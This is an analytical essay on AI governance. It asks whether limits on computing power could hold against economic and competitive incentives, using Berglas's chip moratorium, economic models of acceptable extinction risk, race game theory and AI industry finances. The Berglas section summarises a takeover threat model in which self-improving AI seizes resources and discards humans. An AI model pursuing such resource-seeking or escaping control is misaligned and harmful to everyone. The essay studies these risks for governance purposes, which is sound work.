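# Whether the Power of Computers Can Be Limited Despite the Incentives to Increase It

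## The proposal to limit computers and the objection from incentives

Proposals to limit the power of computers form a small branch of AI governance. Their supporters fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and doubt that anyone could control it. They would restrict the machinery such a system needs. The usual objection is that more capable machines bring their owners money and power, so companies and states will keep building them whatever the danger, and anyone who holds back will fall behind. The strength of this objection depends partly on economics and politics, and partly on what exactly the law would limit.

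### Berglas's moratorium

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas (2008) put the proposal unusually bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, an essay he was still revising in 2012. He began with the idea that a computer about as good at programming as people are could write an improved copy of itself, which could then write a better one, and so on, a process now known as recursive self-improvement. He expected competition among such programs to favour those that seized resources, and he saw no reason for the winner to keep humans around.

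Berglas did not think a law against writing the program could work, because once the field came close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job. He thought little might be missing. He roughly estimated that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans that bears on intelligence comes to about a hundredth of a megabyte of data, so a few good insights might solve the problem quite suddenly.

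A factory for advanced processors needs ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists, so nobody can run one from a garage. Berglas therefore proposed outlawing the production of faster chips to deprive any artificial intelligence of computing power. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent, arguing that building an atomic bomb is relatively easy for someone who already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but that making the fuel is very hard and states control it strongly, though imperfectly. He also argued that people would reject even a safe and affordable car if it ran on plutonium, because nobody wants plutonium scattered throughout society.

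Berglas argued that existing computers might already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Ordinary computers of the time could understand speech almost as well as people, a task that he estimated uses well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop computer should therefore at least match a whole brain, and supercomputers or networks of hijacked home computers were not far from that speed. He concluded that governments should ideally make new processors weaker and destroy the existing ones. He suggested a limit of 10 megahertz and 1 megabyte of memory, roughly equivalent to a desktop computer of 1990 and about a thousandth as powerful as the machines he was writing on. He claimed this would be enough for virtually all of the most useful applications, except perhaps games with high-definition graphics.

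By his own figures, ten thousand desktop computers match a brain and the permitted machine has a thousandth of a desktop's power, so ten million permitted machines would also match a brain. A world with a computer in every office would contain many more than that. Connecting them into one useful system would be slow and awkward, but the example suggests that limiting the speed of a single chip is not enough.

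Berglas claimed only that his "crude solution" might delay disaster by some decades or centuries, during which research on safe AI could continue. He also conceded that hardware rarely held AI back at the time, because people did not know how to write the software. Developers have since made much of their progress by training larger models on more chips, so a limit on hardware would now slow AI development in a way that it would not have in 2008.

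The idea won little support at the time. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They discussed Berglas together with the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had pointed to the small number of chip factories as an easy target for regulators. They classed both proposals as "relinquishment", the abandonment of technology that could lead to AGI. They did not consider relinquishment viable, because they found no precedent for people permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology and no theoretical reason to expect that they would. A footnote cites a personal communication in which Berglas said he had changed his mind and no longer believed that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise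 prevent AGI.

He gave no reasons in the footnote, so it is hard to know which step of the proposal he had stopped believing in. The survey's verdict is also narrower than it looks. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation, arguing that states have brought many technologies under international rules and that an arms race would be among the worst outcomes. They did not separately judge a limit on chips that lasted twenty years and left most computing alone, which would fall somewhere between regulation and relinquishment.

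### The argument that nobody will stop

Fifteen years before Berglas wrote, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected any such law to fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and dreaded it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

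Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each gain in the capability of AI pays, in money or in power, for whoever makes it.
2. There is no level of capability at which the next gain stops paying.
3. Whoever abstains loses to whoever does not.
4. Nobody can bind everyone.

If all four hold, developers will exceed any limit the law sets, and if the law stops some of them, others will take their place. Berglas accepted much of this. He wrote that people are competitive and will want AI to beat other politicians, companies, research groups and nations.

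The claim that each gain in computer power is beneficial has the most everyday evidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that employers replace workers one task at a time, when a machine can do the job nearly as well for less money. In a later book, *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, Berglas expected intelligent machines to arrive in the same way, as a succession of ever more intelligent software tools that people put to practical use. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, stress how widely the benefits spread. They found it hard to imagine the US government forcing people back from Google to the search engines of 1997 on the grounds that better language processing is a step towards AGI. Wall Street would not give up its trading programs while foreign competitors kept theirs, nor would the military give up its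 planning software. A limit would have to overcome all of these interests at once. However, the claim is only that each gain benefits the party that decides whether to adopt it. A gain can be profitable for a company and leave everyone else worse off, as with pollution, which is why there are laws against it.

A long run of profitable steps does not establish the much stronger claim that the next gain will be profitable at every level of computer power. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that as narrow systems take over routine work, the remaining tasks, which need flexibility, make up a growing part of the economy, so the reward for a machine that can do them rises. This is a good reason to expect the incentive to strengthen on the way to human-level AI. But it does not establish what a further gain is worth once machines do nearly every job, and it leaves out the chance that the next step kills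 the developer along with everyone else. Economists have built models to find out when a stopping point exists.

The premise about abstaining is meant to explain why fear of that outcome isn't enough to make a developer stop. Goertzel and Pitt thought that if one nation slowed its research, others would very probably speed up theirs to gain an advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar point about companies. The more developers there are, the more risk each will take, reasoning that somebody else would otherwise take it first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same case in a long essay on the risks of powerful AI, published in January 2026. Quartz summarised its thesis as being that the prize is too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. How much an abstainer loses depends on the kind of advantage at stake, though. Second place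 in a market can still be a good business, but it may be worth far less if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, or if the contest is a military one.

I think the argument depends mostly on its last premise. The other three explain why no party stops alone, but not why the parties could not all stop together. A government that dreads the race and continues only because it fears losing has good reason to want a limit that also binds its rivals.

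The critics' best arguments concern software. Vinge was writing about laws that forbid thinking machines. Goertzel and Pitt argued that outsiders could hardly monitor AGI research, and that nobody could say where harmless narrow AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusions. They also asked who would stop a hedge fund programmer from secretly replacing the approved learning algorithm with a better one. Berglas could have agreed with all of this, since these difficulties are why he turned to limiting chips, whose speed can be measured and whose factories are hard to hide.

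Goertzel and Pitt also explain why nuclear power, which government policy did slow down, was a special case. Its perceived economic benefit was modest and confined to one sector, its risks were immediate, and it was clear what the rules covered. A limit on chips would also be clearly defined, but it looks less promising in the other respects, because nearly every industry uses chips and the danger that worries Berglas lies in the future.

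### What a law could limit

Freethink's *Computer scientist explains why even in the age of AI* divides the power of a computer into the number of operations the hardware performs per second and the efficiency of the algorithms it runs. A law on hardware affects only the number of operations. People in AI governance call the computing power used for AI "compute" and measure it in chips, chip-hours or operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

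A rate and a total are easy to confuse here. The speed of a machine is a rate, in FLOP per second. Sotala and Yampolskiy give 10^16 FLOP per second for the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, against estimates for the human brain that run from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second (they warn that the two units do not convert reliably). The size of a computing job is a total:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of the maximum speed actually achieved

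For example, if ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, ran for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Jobs of this kind, which produce a model, are called training. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. A developer typically trains a model once, at great expense, and then pays for inference every time somebody uses it.

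Algorithms also become more efficient. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. A fixed limit on compute therefore allows more capable models over time. For example, if researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, a limit of 10^25 FLOP allows what a limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP allowed before, even if the law and the chips stay the same.

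A compute cap, meaning a legal maximum on computing power, could apply to at least four different things.

Berglas chose to limit the speed of chips. Inspectors would work at the chip factories and design firms, which are few. But the rule would restrict weather forecasting and video games as heavily as AI, and the formula shows that a developer could make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them longer. If the law cut the speed of each chip in the example to a thousandth, the same job would need either ten million chips or about 270 years. Connecting ten million chips would be costly and inefficient, so the cap would slow such a project but not make it impossible in principle.

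**The number of chips.** A state could limit how many advanced chips a company or country may hold, or how many factories may make. Export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad without a licence, partly do this by limiting the chips that reach particular countries. Someone with few chips can still do more computation by running them for longer, and the limits make smuggling profitable. Chips already sold also remain in use unless somebody collects them, which is why Berglas wanted to destroy existing processors.

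A law could limit the size of a training run by forbidding anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. This would not affect ordinary computing or the sale of existing models. A compute threshold is less strict. Developers may exceed it, but they must then meet requirements such as reporting or testing. Both rules become less effective as algorithms improve, and developers can also improve a model's results outside the training run, for instance by using more compute for each answer.

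**The share of compute spent on AI research.** A company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, uses its chips to serve customers, train new models and run experiments to find better methods. A law could restrict the experiments without restricting service to customers. Of the four limits, this one would interfere least with present income. It also directly targets recursive self-improvement, since an AI that does AI research needs chips for its experiments, as a human researcher does. But it seems the hardest limit to check, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers, and an inspector would need to know what they are computing as well as how much.

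The objection from incentives is stronger against some of these limits than others. A cap on chip speed gives the whole computer industry and its customers a reason to oppose it. A cap on the largest training runs affects only a handful of companies, though they stand to lose a great deal.

### What "feasible" means

People who say that a limit on computers is or is not feasible may have any of three things in mind.

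A limit is technically enforceable if the parties can verify whether others are keeping to it and respond when they are not. Verification depends on things such as the size of factories, the electricity that data centres draw and the records that chips can keep. Incentives determine how hard people will try to cheat, but a strong wish to cheat does not by itself make cheating easy.

Political attainability depends on whether enough governments would adopt the limit, particularly those whose companies are ahead. Berglas distinguished this from enforcement when he wrote that controls on bomb-making materials could be stronger if the political will existed. Vinge's argument applies only partly to this question. He granted that governments might pass laws, and even that all of them might be afraid, but he denied that this would stop anyone for long.

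That claim is about durability, meaning whether a limit keeps working after it is adopted. Algorithmic progress weakens a limit over time. The reward for breaking it may also grow every year, because the first party to defect gains more as the forbidden capability becomes more valuable. A limit can therefore fail even if it is easy to verify and popular at the start.

Whether a limit is durable also depends on how long it needs to last. Sotala and Yampolskiy asked whether people could give up such a technology permanently, and a limit that collapsed after fifteen years would fail by that standard. Someone who wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it, might get most of what they hoped for from those fifteen years, provided that researchers used the time to learn how to control later systems.

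## What economic theory and game theory say about a stopping point

The objection's first three premises are that each gain in AI capability benefits whoever makes it, that further gains will always do so, and that those who abstain lose. These are claims about incentives, so economists can work out what would have to be true for them to hold.

### When one more chip stops paying

A company deciding how much compute to buy compares the income it expects from one more chip with what the chip costs, and keeps buying until the two are equal. Suppose, using invented figures, that each doubling of its chips brings in another $10 billion a year, and that a chip costs $20,000 a year to own and run. Going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 adds $2 billion a year in costs, far less than the $10 billion gained. Going from 800,000 to 1.6 million adds $16 billion, which is more than the gain. The company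 stops at about 720,000 chips, where one more would bring in only the $20,000 a year that it costs.

The stopping point changes with the price of chips and the quality of methods. If chips become half as expensive, the same developer stops at 1.44 million chips, and if better methods also raise the value of a doubling, it stops at an even higher number. Companies may therefore want more computing power every year for decades, even though each year has a stopping point. The second premise is literally true only if the return on an extra chip stays above its cost however many chips the developer already has. Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think this could happen. If chips used for AI research make all later research more productive, the next chip could be worth more than the last, and the developer would buy as many as it could finance.

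The same arithmetic shows roughly how a compute cap can cost a company fairly little overall and still give it a good reason to cheat. A law that held this developer to 360,000 chips would cost it $10 billion of income and save it about $7 billion in chips, a net loss of about $3 billion a year. But under the cap, one extra smuggled chip would earn it about $40,000 a year, twice what a chip costs.

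The developer's calculation leaves out costs that fall on other people, which economists call externalities. Suppose the next step carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the company's future profits are worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose $10 billion on average. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a typical 40-year-old American's life at around $10 million. Economists infer such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that rate, a 1% risk to 340 million Americans costs them about $34 trillion. A step that earns between $10 billion and $34 trillion would therefore benefit the company but leave the country worse off. Counting the shareholders' own lives would change little, since ten thousand shareholders would add only $1 billion to the company's side of the calculation.

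Private and social returns also differ in more ordinary ways. Part of what a developer earns from a better model is business taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. But customers and imitators get benefits that the developer cannot charge for, so companies might well stop too early if AI were harmless. They go past the point that is best for society only if the harm to others outweighs those benefits.

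### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones asked what someone would choose who counted everybody's gains and losses. In his simpler model, a planner decides for how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consumption:

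e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer makes everyone richer but puts everything they have at risk. The two effects balance when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. The planner should continue while v(c) is below g/δ and stop when it reaches that ratio.

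Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk is ten, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

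Economists use a parameter, γ, to describe how quickly utility levels off as consumption rises. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. If γ is higher than 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the chance of extinction is 4%. With γ at 3, the planner stops in less than two and a half years, when the chance of extinction is 2%. The planner has a reason to stop early because people who are already comfortable would gain little from more consumption and could still lose their lives.

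The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. At a risk of 2% a year, g/δ is five, which is below six, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. At 1.5%, the formula gives a planner with logarithmic utility just under seven years instead of 40. Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up", and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the risk precisely enough to choose between them.

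In a second model, the danger comes as a single gamble when society adopts the AI. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk of extinction than fast growth does. Medical progress justifies much more, because living longer and avoiding extinction are benefits of the same kind. Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. A planner who gives future people nearly full weight accepts almost no risk if AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives, but may accept a risk above 90% if AI also halves the death rate.

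In Jones's model, the planner has no option to wait for the AI to become safer, although Jones notes that waiting might be best. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simpler rule, that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks that superintelligence could have removed that year. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of another civilisation-ending catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence would abolish both, a year of delay has to reduce the risk from AI by only 1 percentage point if one counts individual lives, or 0.1 if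 one counts the survival of civilisation. He thinks delay could do this quite easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, counting only people alive today, concluded that a slowdown should last a few years at most.

Jones's formula also applies to a profit-maximising company. The company values each dollar equally, so its v is one, and it stops only when the yearly risk exceeds the yearly growth in its profits. If profits grow by 10% a year, it continues until the risk exceeds 10% a year. Jones's planner would refuse to start if the risk were above about 1.7%. At any risk between about 1.7% and 10%, the company therefore has a reason to continue even though the planner has a reason to stop it.

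### Two games with the same players

The third premise concerns competitors. People who favour racing usually describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view, then disputes the payoffs it assumes.

Suppose two countries each value a world led by themselves at 100, a world led by the rival at 20, a shared order at 60 and extinction at 0. Each believes the risk of extinction is 20% if it rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 30% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that rushes alone can expect 80% of 100, or 80. If both rush, each has an even chance of getting there first. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff.

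| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 54, 54 | 14, 80 |
| **A rushes** | 80, 14 | 47, 47 |

If country B slows down, country A gets a payoff of 80 by rushing and 54 by slowing down. If B rushes, A gets 47 by rushing and 14 by slowing down. A therefore rushes whatever B does, and B does the same, so each gets 47 when both could have had 54 by slowing down.

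Carlsmith uses more frightening figures. He supposes a 50% risk of extinction if a country gets there first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. With the other values unchanged, the table becomes:

| Stag hunt | B slows down | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 54, 54 | 8, 50 |
| **A rushes** | 50, 8 | 29, 29 |

If B slows down, A now does better by slowing down too. If B rushes, A still does better by rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both slowing down and both rushing are equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by switching alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this form, and calls it a trust dilemma.

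With these values, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the perceived risk of rushing passes 46%. Other beliefs could change it too. If victory were worth only 65 instead of 100, the first table would become a stag hunt even at a 20% risk. If the countries thought that going slowly would leave a 45% risk of extinction instead of 10%, the second table would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. How much safety research could achieve with the extra time therefore matters as much as how dangerous it is to rush.

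A stag hunt can still end with both countries rushing. In the second table, country A should slow down only if it is at least 84% sure that B will do the same. If both countries put the risk of rushing at 70% for themselves and 80% for the rival, A needs to be only 35% sure. A government that is only moderately afraid therefore needs strong assurance about its rival, which verification could provide.

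Carlsmith also describes less symmetrical cases. If a country's own rush adds to the danger that its rival has already created, slowing down may be best whatever the rival does. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush in any case and won't want even a mutual slowdown. He mainly warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because in a stag hunt a country that assumes its rival will race has a good reason to race too.

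*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, in its formal model, two rival countries would both reduce safety to the minimum. The model defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down to improve safety loses ground. This measure has no term for catastrophe, so the result applies to governments that care only about relative power and may not hold for those that also fear extinction.

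### How rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when no team can leave the race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

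If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater chance that its victory ends in disaster. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e), and falls as skill matters more relative to risk-taking (μ).

The results also depend on what the teams know. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

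| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the outcome worse in this model because teams can see when they need to gamble, as a team does when it knows it is too weak to have much chance of winning safely. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes large risks when the runner-up is close behind. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 substantially lowers the three figures for five teams, to 20%, 44% and 45%.

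Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model helps to explain why rivals might release AI too hastily, but it cannot show that they would never stop, because it gives the teams no option to stop. It also caps enmity at 1, which leaves out rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory and would presumably take even greater risks.

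### Races in which the players can stop

More recent models include that option. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each choose at any moment how fast to develop, from a complete halt to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace that is slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Development costs nothing, and a firm's profits keep growing with its capability, so apart from the danger, the first two premises of the objection hold completely.

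The firms still stop in some cases. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing, meaning lasting joint restraint, is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, only pacing is. Firms in this model can stop without an agreement or concern for the public, because each is protecting its own future profits.

The firms may tolerate a great deal of danger before they slow down, though. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year when both race at full speed, safety research moves half as fast, and being ahead of that research carries a constant risk. Together, the two firms then earn more by keeping pace with safety research only if the risk exceeds 5% a year. Jones's planner would have refused 10% growth at a third of that risk. Keeping pace also requires each firm to resist the temptation to pull ahead alone.

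Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, but rivals in their model use it differently. Each team chooses only once, and uses information to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond to cheating. An agreement to limit compute would resemble this model more closely, provided that inspectors could detect violations in time.

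*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and lets the catastrophe be worse than anything a rival's victory could bring. When the states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it less, the result may be a stag hunt. In other cases, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, or both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings less advantage, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

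Two of the authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence, but the authors concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. They expect these conditions to improve as fear of losing control grows.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because finishing second would be worse still. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That conclusion may be too strong. If winning would leave a state worse off than if neither side raced, it should stay out when it is certain its rival will. A promise alone probably wouldn't give it that certainty, but reliable inspections might, without changing the payoffs.

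*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) turns such a race into an experimental game. In each round, two companies choose between a safe move that advances them by 1 and an unsafe one that advances them by 1.5. A race lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe move adds to the risk that the company that made it will lose everything at the end, but doesn't affect its rival's risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a case in which two companies must each either always play safe or never do so. If both play safe, each expects 59 points. An unsafe company facing a safe one expects 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. If the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between these values either outcome is stable. Players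 in the experiment took more risks when they fell behind, so a company or country that thinks it is losing may be the hardest to keep within a limit.

### Does competition decide in the end?

All these models treat stopping as the players' decision. According to technological determinism, their wishes may matter little in the long run, because technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Many historians use the term as a criticism. When they study particular inventions closely, they find that people argued and made choices, and that many designs could have turned out differently.

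Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance work at Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile the two views in his academic research. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted the saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." A community may choose its way of life for a time, but if another gains wealth or military strength from a new technology, the first eventually has to adopt it or lose its resources to the second. Choices may therefore look much freer in a history of one workshop over ten years than in a history of a continent over five hundred.

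His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan did without firearms for roughly two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and after about fifteen years of upheaval Japan began modernising as fast as it could.

This is good evidence that abstaining alone can fail, but weaker evidence against a twenty-year limit on compute that covers all the main competitors. Japan's policy lasted far longer than that, although the sea protected it and rival AI developers have no comparable barrier. More importantly, competition of this kind selects between groups that follow different rules. If every serious competitor is under the same limit, none can gain an advantage by exceeding it without leaving the agreement or cheating.

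Selection also works by letting the winners survive, so it offers no protection against a technology that kills winners and losers alike. Dafoe's thesis similarly allowed that a society could beat its rivals and still fail because it destroyed its environment. He also said that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He suggested that important ideas behind today's AI had to wait until computing was cheap enough to use them, and that somebody was then almost bound to use them. If that is right, limiting compute could delay discoveries that would be very hard to forbid directly.

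Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for choosing restraint. His basic argument is that safety research takes time, and that if people cannot slow AI down when survival depends on it, they will die. He thinks opponents who accept that such a situation is realistic should answer this argument.

He largely agrees with Dafoe about what a single developer can achieve. It can use any lead it has to work on safety, but only until the others catch up. It can also leave the race, but the remaining developers will go on creating the danger. He therefore puts more weight on collective restraint. He is comparatively hopeful about restraint within one country, because it is an ordinary task of government to solve problems that private companies cannot solve separately. There is no such authority between countries, and he doubts that creating a world government would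 be wise.

Carlsmith thinks chips are the most promising place to apply pressure, because frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. He responds to doubts that humanity is capable of the effort by citing the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. But the Allies were fighting an enemy they could see, and they could spend the money without its consent. A limit on AI may need similar effort from governments that distrust each other, against a danger that some of them doubt.

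Carlsmith admits that restraint could also do harm by concentrating power in few hands or by giving ground to authoritarian states. He expects restraint to become less effective as algorithms improve, and thinks keeping AI development stopped for several decades would be difficult. In his essay he argues for being able to stop, but he doesn't firmly predict that governments will.

Dafoe mainly describes what happens when some competitors stay outside a rule for a long time, whereas Carlsmith asks whether the important competitors could accept a common rule for long enough to make AI safer. Both can be right if the safety research finishes before competition destroys the limit.

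### What the models need to be told

A stopping point is possible in theory, but where it falls depends on quantities that can't be derived from a model. One is how quickly the returns to compute fall, which determines whether a developer runs out of profitable uses for chips before it runs out of money. This is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since companies report what they earn and spend.

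The danger is much harder to measure. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Such surveys record opinions about an event that has never happened. The models also require an estimate of how much a year of delay would reduce the danger, and there is even less evidence about that.

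The behaviour of governments and companies depends more on how dangerous they believe a technology is than on how dangerous it actually is. Widespread fear could lead them to pause, and its absence would lead them to race, whether or not the technology is safe. Their beliefs about rivals also matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and warns the United States against provoking it. If that assessment is correct, the United States could provoke a race by treating a Chinese one as certain.

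## How large the incentives are and what limits growth without any law

AI companies' financial accounts give a rough idea of what a more capable model is worth to its maker. By late 2026 sales were very large, but the industry was spending far more than it earned from AI. Much of that spending was on computers for models and customers it did not have yet.

### Sales, profits and promises

Customers pay a great deal for more capable AI. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its revenue that quarter was $17 billion. This was about 47% more than the $11.6 billion of the previous quarter, and about twelve times the $1.4 billion of the same quarter in 2025.

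Anthropic is not consistently profitable. Its operating expenses of $17.5 billion left it with an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing capacity that it had rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a poor measure of whether selling AI is profitable. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

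OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). The rate had hardly changed in two months, even though OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2, in that time. A new model can evidently fail to raise revenue, at least for a while and when rivals also have good models.

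The companies' spending commitments are much larger than their revenue. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or raising money to meet these commitments.

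The companies that own most of the data centres are making a similar bet. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet was about $97 billion in 2020 and over four times as much in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Their large profits come mostly from older businesses such as advertising, software and online retail, so their spending on AI is evidence of what they expect to earn from it.

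Expected profit is enough to make a company build, so thin current profits do not refute the objection from incentives. But an incentive that depends on expected profit is more fragile, because expectations can change faster than income.

### What the boom adds to output

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Furman concludes that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

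He left out any gains in productivity, which he called "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity so far. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think large and lasting gains are likely, so a law that delayed more capable AI could eventually cost far more than the buildout now contributes.

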